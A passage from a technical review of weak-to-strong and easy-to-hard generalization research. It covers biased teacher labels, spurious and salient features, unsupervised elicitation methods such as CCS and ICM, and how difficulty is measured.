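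If the student gives the teacher's label a probability r, this loss is (1 − r^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log r. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the loss's gradient as the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by r^q. With q = 0.7, a label with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, while one with a probability of 0.05 keeps only 12%. Labels that the student rates as very unlikely can therefore have little effect on its training.

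The table shows the average improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Benchmark | Teacher's data | Student's data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | Imbalanced | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Waterbirds | Imbalanced | Balanced | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | Imbalanced | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BFFHQ | Imbalanced | Balanced | 3.1% | 3.6% |
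| BG-COCO | Balanced | Imbalanced | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| BG-COCO | Imbalanced | Balanced | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | Balanced | Imbalanced | 12.2% | – |
| ImageNet-9 | Imbalanced | Balanced | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved a biased teacher, balanced student data and a pair that included MAE. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on BFFHQ when MAE was paired with CLIP, and on BG-COCO it fell by 3.5% with DINOv2 and 3.1% with ConvNeXt. But other comparisons with MAE showed some of the largest improvements, up to 24%. On Waterbirds, Enhanced-W2S also did better than Burns and colleagues' method, which adds a loss term that rewards confident predictions.

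Liu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With a biased teacher, training on all the examples instead of just the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.7 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. With a balanced teacher, the two components mattered about equally.

The method doesn't use group labels, but it does need other information. The researchers chose the fraction of examples and the value of q by searching over several settings, using validation images with true labels held out from the balanced test data. They also allowed only fractions of 60% or less when the teacher was biased and the student's data was balanced. A developer would have to know that these conditions held before applying the same restriction.

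### Whether confidence identifies correct labels

A student that relies on the background may be confident about the images it gets wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined this problem in classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. On five datasets with known spurious correlations, average accuracy rose as the classifiers abstained more often. But accuracy fell for the worst group in CelebA, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong on that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the cases, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

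A teacher that abstains when it is unsure works the same way, so raising its confidence threshold can make the labels it gives more accurate on average but less accurate for the minority group.

Enhanced-W2S can work despite this when the confident examples come from a group the teacher labels well. With a biased teacher and balanced student data, Liu and colleagues found that the images the student was most confident about were almost all from the majority group, and that the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. In the earlier example, keeping only majority images would reduce the share of wrong labels from 22.5% to 5%. The filter helps by removing a group the teacher labels badly, so confidence doesn't need to separate right from wrong answers within that group.

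Like the AI agents' filter, Enhanced-W2S may discard the only examples that distinguish the core feature from the spurious one. This removes useful evidence if the teacher labels most minority examples correctly. If the teacher labels them mostly by the background, discarding them may be worthwhile, but the student must then rely on its pretrained representation to classify minority images correctly. The higher worst-group accuracy suggests that the stronger image models could often do so.

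This explanation has gaps. Liu and colleagues show the make-up of the confident examples for only two pairs, neither of which includes MAE, so it is unclear whether the filter kept mislabelled minority images in the cases that failed. The explanation also doesn't account for the improvement with a balanced teacher, where removing minority images should widen the mismatch. For that setting, Liu and colleagues suggest that confident examples clearly show all the relevant features, which would discourage reliance on any one of them, but they do not test this separately.

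The choice of loss can also help or harm the student. *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses generalized cross-entropy to deliberately make one model more biased, while training a second model to concentrate on the examples that are difficult for the first. Liu and colleagues reply that their use is different because they apply the loss to a confident subset of pseudolabels, where it limits the influence of the teacher's mistakes. But in both cases the loss favours labels to which the model already assigns high probability. This helps a student that has begun to learn the core feature, but could entrench the spurious feature in one that hasn't.

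### Group effects in ordinary distillation

Knowledge distillation usually works in the opposite direction, with a large teacher training a smaller student, and the student commonly gets true labels as well as the teacher's predictions. Even so, distillation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some groups.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained an ImageNet classifier by distillation from a teacher with the same architecture. Compared with the same network trained only on true labels, the distilled classifier was 0.4 points more accurate on average but 2.6 points less accurate on the ten worst classes. On a dataset of personal records, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

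They traced the damage to classes on which the teacher was often confidently wrong. Rarity alone did not explain it, since when they made some classes rare by removing images, the worst class lost 1.5 points on a dataset with 100 classes but gained 4.4 points on one with ten. One of their remedies relies less on the teacher and more on true labels for classes where the teacher is unreliable, so it cannot be used in weak-to-strong training without true labels.

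A biased teacher can also make a student's accuracy uneven across groups when it would otherwise have been even. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a face classifier that did equally well across races when trained independently. When it was trained with a more accurate but biased teacher, its accuracy improved overall, but less for the race on which the teacher did poorly.

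Spurious features produce a similar pattern. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) compared teachers and students on two language tasks and two image tasks, including Waterbirds, using ordinary training and eight methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. Students generally did worse than their larger teachers on examples where the spurious feature misleads, even when the teacher had been trained not to rely on it. A larger teacher did not reliably help, and in one comparison it widened the smallest student's gap between ordinary and difficult test examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

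Part of this difference comes from the students' size. Compared with models of the same size trained without a teacher, distilled students did better on ordinary examples and about equally well on difficult ones. Distillation therefore widened the gap mainly by improving performance on examples where the shortcut works. Some students also answered correctly where their teachers failed, so they did not copy their teachers completely.

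These experiments are evidence that a student can take on its teacher's group-specific mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how much damage a weak teacher does, because a weak-to-strong student has a better representation than its teacher and more capacity to depart from the teacher's labels. Developers who know the groups can also weight them differently during distillation. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and heart scans with this approach.

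### Weak labels for preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a related change between training and testing in language models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, they trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on weak labels from teachers with 1 to 2 billion. They trained each teacher-student pair on one preference dataset, such as helpfulness ratings, and tested it on others of the same general kind.

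Students could do well on the collection they had trained on and still transfer poorly. With standard weak-to-strong training, they averaged only 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling set by a strong model trained on true labels on familiar data, but 6.4 points below the corresponding ceiling on unfamiliar data. The weak labels accounted for only a small part of the 6.4-point gap, since about 5.2 points remained when the students trained on true labels instead.

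Le and colleagues suspected that training moved the students' representations towards features specific to one collection, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original pretrained representation. With the penalty, a Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 collection beat its teacher on another helpfulness collection by 8.2 points, up from 1.5 without it. This is some evidence that it helps to preserve pretrained features, as Liu and colleagues did by freezing them. But with the same two collections, a Qwen student matched its teacher without the penalty and scored 2.6 points below it with the penalty.

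These collections differ in prompts, writing styles and annotators at once, and Le and colleagues did not divide them into majority and minority groups. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a mismatch in minority shares affects language models as it did image classifiers. *DC-W2S* (2026) is closer in method to Enhanced-W2S, since it selects the most useful examples from noisy weak labels to train reward models for biological reasoning. However, it studies label noise rather than minority groups.

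## Salient features that compete with the intended one in language models

Le and colleagues tried to keep their students' representations close to the pretrained ones. This can help only if the pretrained representations favour the right feature. A pretrained language model represents opinion, genre, writing style and much else, so training on a few thousand pseudolabels mostly selects among features the student already has. Salience is how prominently a pretrained model represents a feature, and so how readily training picks it up. Unlike simplicity bias, it depends on pretraining.

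### Training data that fit two features

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. In each task, either of two features predicts the labels in the training data, and the test data separate the two. In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while the negative sentences have neither. A classifier could learn the grammatical rule or just look for "the". Each test sentence has only one of the two features.

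The other tasks also pair a grammatical feature with a surface feature, such as sentence length or title case. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

Most of the models could learn every feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels, although two of the grammatical features required about 100 million words of pretraining. When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fitted the labels, the 12 models mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model followed the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one. Models therefore needed much more pretraining to develop a tendency to use grammatical features than to be able to learn them.

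The researchers then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule with between 10 and 30 such sentences. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. The public model's sources were also more varied, so its advantage may not come only from the amount of text.

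The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without any extra sentences, but they relied heavily on title case. Under weak supervision, the sentences that break such a pattern are minority examples, which a teacher may mislabel or leave uncovered.

### Predicting which feature a model will use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict whether a model would rely on the core feature or the spurious one. Their two predictors were how much more easily the model extracts the core feature than the spurious one, and how often the spurious feature appears without the core one in the training data. Such examples are evidence against relying on the spurious feature.

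They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), following *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a receiver has a set of sentences, and a sender must transmit a label for each one indicating whether the feature is present. The sender transmits a first block of labels, trains a classifier on them, and uses its predictions to compress the next block, then retrains on everything sent so far and continues. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, the later labels take few bits and the MDL is low. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the core feature's, so it is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

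The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without a 1. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

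Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with pretrained language models on 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one set, the core feature was agreement between the verb and its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. For each set, they found the smallest share of contrary examples at which a model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was clearly easier to extract, models learned it even if the two features always occurred together. Coverage expansion depends on models learning the core feature in this way when the covered inputs do not separate the two.

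Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. MDL comes from training the same model on similar sentences, so it may mostly measure how fast the model learns a feature.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it varies extractability while keeping the rest of training the same. Its models had to generalize between synthetic languages that shared no words. A model that receives whole words can identify the language from any one of them, whereas a model that receives single characters must combine many. With the same amount of parallel text, accuracy across languages was consistently highest when the language was hardest to identify. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in models trained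 on rewards rather than labels, in tasks where relative extractability ranged from 0.19 to 5.64.

### Weak labels that elicit an existing concept

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels work by eliciting what a student already knows. If so, a concept's salience to the student should matter. They proposed that salience could be measured by how well a linear classifier can read the concept from the student's vectors.

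By this measure, fine-tuning on weak labels made the true concept more salient. A linear classifier trained on true labels was more accurate on the weakly trained student's vectors than on the original model's, and noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The student therefore represented more of the concept than it used, although a developer would need true labels to discover this. Burns and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still had strong linear representations of the intended concept.

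Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the elicitation hypothesis for networks with one hidden layer. Each prompt and response together form a vector x of d numbers. The true reward adds up K tasks, each of which depends on x only through a single direction:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Let θ be the direction for the intended task, such as helpfulness. Pretraining has given the student a subspace V that contains θ, but has not identified θ within it. V has s dimensions, far fewer than d. The student's hidden units form one group per task. The units for the intended task initially point in random directions that lie almost entirely within V. The teacher is a smaller network whose units all point nearly along θ.

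Training repeats three steps:

1. The student generates an input, which almost always lies in V.
2. The teacher scores the input. The algorithm limits this score to a small range and then replaces each score z with z × exp(z).
3. Every hidden unit's weights move in the direction that makes the student's output agree better with the transformed score. The algorithm then rescales the weights to length one.

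The theorem applies if the teacher's errors and the share of inputs outside V are at most about 1/√s. Up to logarithmic factors, about s^(3/2) steps are then enough for a constant fraction of the task's units to point along θ, with an error of about 1/√s. The number of steps does not depend on d, because the student only has to search within V.

The transformation in the second step speeds up the start of training. Let a be a unit's alignment with θ, which is 1 when they point the same way and begins at around 1/√s. The growth rate of a is proportional to a with the transformed scores, but to a^(p−1) with ordinary labels, where p is above 2 and is larger when the reward's direction is harder to detect. If s is 128 and p is 4, a begins near 0.09 and a³ is about 0.0007, so the ordinary rate is 128 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. The proof of the faster rate requires a reward function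 that is symmetric about zero.

In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, units that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the units for a second task kept their own direction. When Awano and Suzuki trained the same student on direct labels instead, it had not learned the task after 20 million steps, and many units for the second task had turned towards the first task's direction. But the direct-label training also used inputs from all d dimensions and left out the transformation, so this is not evidence that weak labels are better than true ones.

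The theorem is also weaker than the empirical results it is meant to explain. It never guarantees the student better alignment than the teacher's own, so it does not prove that the student corrects its teacher on the intended task. The student surpasses the teacher by learning that task while keeping the features for other tasks, which the teacher lacks. The analysis covers the directions of the hidden units, not the accuracy of the final reward.

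### If a rival is more salient

Awano and Suzuki assume that nearly all the student's inputs lie in V, so they in effect assume that the student has already identified the right concept. They do not analyse a rival feature that is more salient than the intended one.

Suppose instead that the inputs lie in the subspace of a competing feature, such as genre. The teacher's score on these inputs depends only on the component of θ in that subspace. If that subspace is orthogonal to the intended feature's subspace, the score is nearly the same for every input, and the student learns almost nothing about the task.

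If the subspaces overlap, the labels push the units towards the direction in the rival's subspace that best aligns with θ. That alignment can be weak. For example, it is at most 0.3 if the part of θ in the rival's subspace has length 0.3. The student could still agree with its teacher on every input it generates, because none of those inputs would distinguish this direction from θ.

The theorem requires the teacher's own units to follow θ closely, so it does not cover a biased teacher that partly follows genre. Such a teacher's scores would push the student towards a mixture of opinion and genre, even if the student's inputs covered both.

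### Probes that found planted features

Unsupervised methods test the role of salience more directly because they use no labels. Their results depend on the model's representation and on the method. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) examined several of these methods, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which was designed to find what a language model represents as true.

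CCS trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. It presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). It then removes the average difference between the two versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. The probe outputs a probability p and minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that is unsure about both. The method's inventors expected that few features other than truth would have this structure.

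Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If each question asks whether a film review is positive, a probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every action film, and the reverse for every romantic comedy. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every review, although the probe's answers depend only on genre. A linear probe cannot express every such feature, however, so the feature that training finds depends on how the model represents them.

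The first experiment planted an irrelevant feature by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. It used vectors from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to compare CCS with two standard methods: k-means, which sorts vectors into clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which they vary most. All three methods identified the reviewer's opinion well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on opinion fell to chance when the words were added. PCA and k-means accurately identified the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. Whether a CCS probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

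A more realistic version stated a character's view, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's view instead of the reviewer's. A supervised classifier worked well in all the experiments, so the vectors still encoded the right answer.

The planted feature can be implicit rather than a visible word. In a topic classification task, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not state her view of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while nearly all did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate, so this feature had a weaker effect than the visible ones.

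These results warrant caution. An instruction-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probe might simply detect whether the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice or one of each, rather than track Alice's beliefs. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a 70% probability that the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency would not be directly helpful either.

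### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised labelling can nevertheless work well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Its score for a set is

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

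where α is a chosen weight. The model itself supplies the probabilities. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem that both have the label "true".

The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search continues. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

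Training pretrained Llama 3 models on ICM's labels matched training on true labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model, and for recognizing common misconceptions, with a 70-billion-parameter model. On a set of chatbot comparisons, training on ICM's labels worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. ICM identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while people reached about 60%.

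These results are good evidence that a model can represent a useful concept before anyone labels it. But ICM rewards coherent labels, and labels based on genre can be as coherent as labels based on opinion.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a result they attribute to the concept's lack of salience.

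No unsupervised method could reliably succeed at this task, because nothing in the poems or the instructions indicates the preference. A weak teacher's labels would indicate it, and the word "sun" should be easy to detect. The test therefore shows a limit of learning without labels, but it doesn't show that a weakly supervised student would fail to learn the preference.

### Cues in mathematics, politics and online comments

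*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on data with a competing feature. These experiments used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The question alone |
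| Few-shot prompting with random labels | Examples whose labels are random |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Examples with the model's own labels, which it revises over several rounds |
| CCS and PCA probes | Vectors for unlabelled examples of the task |
| Easy-to-hard probe | True labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers |
| Mixed probe | The CCS loss on the task, plus true labels for the number comparisons |
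| Ensembles | Many random probes or PCA components, weighted by agreement with the rest or by performance on the number comparisons |

They also included a single random probe as a baseline. They used a probe and a few-shot prompt as ceilings, both with true labels for the task itself. They did not run ICM, but bootstrapped prompting had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

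The first task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a cue to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the cue carried no information about which solution was correct.

| Cue | Change to the prompt | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor is said to favour one answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
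| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three. Another explanation is that a professor's opinion is usually evidence about the right answer, while punctuation and tense are not. A model that gives weight to the professor's opinion may be applying a rule that works in most text but does not help in this dataset.

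The second task used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better, except those from ensembles of PCA components. A clear instruction was therefore not enough to select the intended feature.

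Salience may not be the only cause here either. A model can usually recognize a statement's leaning from its wording alone, but checking whether the statement is true can require facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have. Such a model could fail to label statements by truth even if no other feature competed.

The third task used Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. In a post about the paper, Canavan and colleagues say that the PCA ensembles, which had avoided political leaning on LIAR, did not help on Civil Comments.

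The ensembles and mixed methods were meant to solve this problem. An ensemble might include a probe for the intended feature even if a rival is more salient, and labels from an easy task might help exclude the rival. These methods sometimes did better than the others, but none did so reliably. An existing correction, which groups similar vectors and subtracts each group's average from its vectors, made little difference to the sycophancy results. Rescaling the ensembles' probes to have equal influence made performance worse. Different methods succeeded on LIAR and Civil Comments, so a developer without true labels would not know which one to trust.

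The test gave the probes two advantages that a developer without true labels could not give them. Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", and they chose the model layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, could also follow the wrong feature when tested on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, which have no correct answer. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct, and CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

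None of these experiments fine-tuned the model or trained it on a weak teacher's labels. Canavan and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong methods rely on similar losses, so similar failures are plausible. But a teacher's labels add information that the unsupervised methods lack. In the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, even a small share of examples that contradicted a spurious feature could overcome the model's reliance on it, if the core feature was easy enough to extract. A salient competing feature should do the most harm when the teacher's labels fit both features, or when the teacher relies on the competing feature.

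### Whether salience explains these failures

Salience can explain why a method found the wrong feature only if it can be measured independently of that failure. Canavan and colleagues did not measure it independently. They saw that the methods followed political leaning rather than factual correctness and inferred that leaning is more salient, which they present as a hypothesis.

Farquhar and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because they plotted the vectors, which grouped more clearly by "Banana" and "Shed" than by opinion. This helps explain the behaviour of CCS more than that of PCA, because PCA finds the direction of greatest variation by design and CCS does not look for it. The poem result was a genuine prediction, but it was based on the design of the task rather than a measurement of the model.

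Lovering and colleagues ran the strongest test of the idea, because they measured extractability separately and then compared it with what the models learned. Their sentences were generated, their models are now several years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on a large student with a weak teacher.

Different measures of salience can disagree. A feature can be quick to learn, easy for a linear classifier to read, responsible for much of the variation between vectors, or relevant to the question in the prompt. The word "sun" is probably quick to learn but has little to do with the quality of a poem. In the reviews with planted words, a supervised classifier could still read the reviewer's opinion, although the planted words accounted for more of the variation. How easily a feature can be extracted can also differ from how much the model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural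 Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods intended to stop a model from relying on a bias can make that bias easier to extract from its representations.

A better test would first measure the MDL of correctness, the professor's opinion, punctuation and tense in the same Llama model. The experimenter would use these values to predict how much each cue will reduce accuracy, and only then train students on a weak teacher's labels. Making one cue more or less prominent, for example by repeating it, would show whether the drop in accuracy changes as predicted. Measuring MDL requires labels for each competing feature, so a developer could use it only to check for features someone has already thought of.

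## Hard cases answered by resemblance to easy ones

One easily overlooked competing feature is how much a question resembles those the student has already learned to answer. This matters most in easy-to-hard generalization, where a teacher reliably labels easy cases and abstains on hard ones. The student may learn a method that works on both, or it may match each hard case to the most similar easy one and repeat that answer.

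### A familiar puzzle with one change

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, so there was a one-half chance of the host opening door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

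Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The host had a one-half chance of opening door 3 wherever the car was. Seeing the goat rules out door 3 but doesn't make door 2 more likely than door 1, so switching wins with probability 1/2. The stock answer is wrong for this version, although the two puzzles differ by only a few words.

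Suppose a teacher can label only the familiar version of the Monty Hall problem, with different names, prizes and door numbers. A student could fit all these labels by calculating how likely the host's action was for each position of the car, or by answering 2/3 whenever a puzzle has three doors, a host and a goat. The host knows where the car is in every labeled puzzle, so training doesn't reward the student for checking whether he knows. Both rules get full marks on held-out rewordings, but only the calculation gives 1/2 when the host has forgotten where the car is and reveals a goat by chance.

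Fascendini and colleagues found that language models did much worse on altered riddles than on the originals. The altered riddles probably produced errors of this kind. But resemblance can also lead to the right answer, and two papers from 2024 found that training on easy cases helps a great deal with hard ones.

### Evidence that easy labels are enough

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), resembles PGR but has a different baseline:

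SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones.

The researchers separated easy from hard questions using six human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They also used a model-based measure, minimum description length (MDL), calculated with smaller models. The questions covered school science, university science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems.

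With eight or ten examples in its prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an SGR between 70% and 100% on all the human measures. The SGR fell somewhat when the gap in difficulty was larger. On university-level questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. In another test, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong.

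Hase and colleagues think the examples elicit knowledge the model already has, in a way that depends little on difficulty. But a model with a high SGR can still often be wrong. If accuracy on hard questions is 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%, but the model still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong with easy examples.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained models on competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3 and tested them on levels 1 to 5. Their main idea was to train an evaluator to judge each step of a solution, as well as a model that writes solutions. Checking a step is often easier than finding it. A hard problem's solution may contain many steps like those in easy solutions, so resemblance is more likely to help the evaluator than to mislead it.

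The evaluator can improve the answers through weighted voting, in which the model writes many solutions and the evaluator's scores determine how much each one counts. This helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% overall, while an unweighted vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The evaluator can also improve the answers by supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, including on hard problems that have no labels. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models that write one solution per problem.

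| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The model trained with labels for easy problems alone did better than the one trained on solutions at every level. But reinforcement learning added 9.7 points on the easy problems and only 1.1 on the hard ones, which is about three more correct answers. So the voting results are better evidence of transfer to hard problems than the reinforcement learning results.

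### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset, using item response theory, a method that testing organizations use for school examinations. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

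1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The analysis finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the answers. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with the same model's results before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

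Gains were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty. As the gap grew, accuracy fell, sometimes below its level before fine-tuning. On a set of professional-level questions, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse on those from the middle of the range upwards. The pattern varied between datasets. On school science questions, there was almost no gain anywhere. On arithmetic word problems, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, but the Llama models mostly did not.

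Part of the disagreement with the earlier papers comes from how difficulty is defined. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The strongest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length in competition mathematics and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in word problems. The professional-level questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. A set that people consider hard can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, and success on those raises the measured transfer.

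*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that on the French trivia topics models found hardest, five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions went from beginner to expert level. The models scored close to chance at every level, apparently because they didn't know the topics.

Human difficulty determines which cases a teacher can label, so it sets the boundary between covered and uncovered inputs. Model difficulty better predicts where the student will fail beyond that boundary. If the two are only weakly related, a student could do well on average across the cases that people cannot label and still do badly on the ones that are hard for models.

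The studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared easy training data with hard training data, while Kordi and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. A model that has already had extensive instruction training may have little to gain from either kind of data. Kordi and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Sun and colleagues got their best results from evaluators. Finally, the hardest bins may contain some labelling errors, because the best models appear to fail a question with a wrong answer key, which makes it look very hard in item response theory.

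### The same problem in a different form

Changing a problem's form can matter more than changing its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied planning problems where the goal is to find the shortest time needed to finish a task. If pasta takes 10 minutes, a sauce takes 15, and mixing them afterwards takes 2, the answer is 17 minutes, because the pasta and sauce can cook at the same time. In general, the answer is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

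One study wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph listing which steps must precede which, and as a computer program, with the same calculation in all three. It trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three. Training usually produced large gains on the same form but unreliable gains on the others, and sometimes made the models worse.

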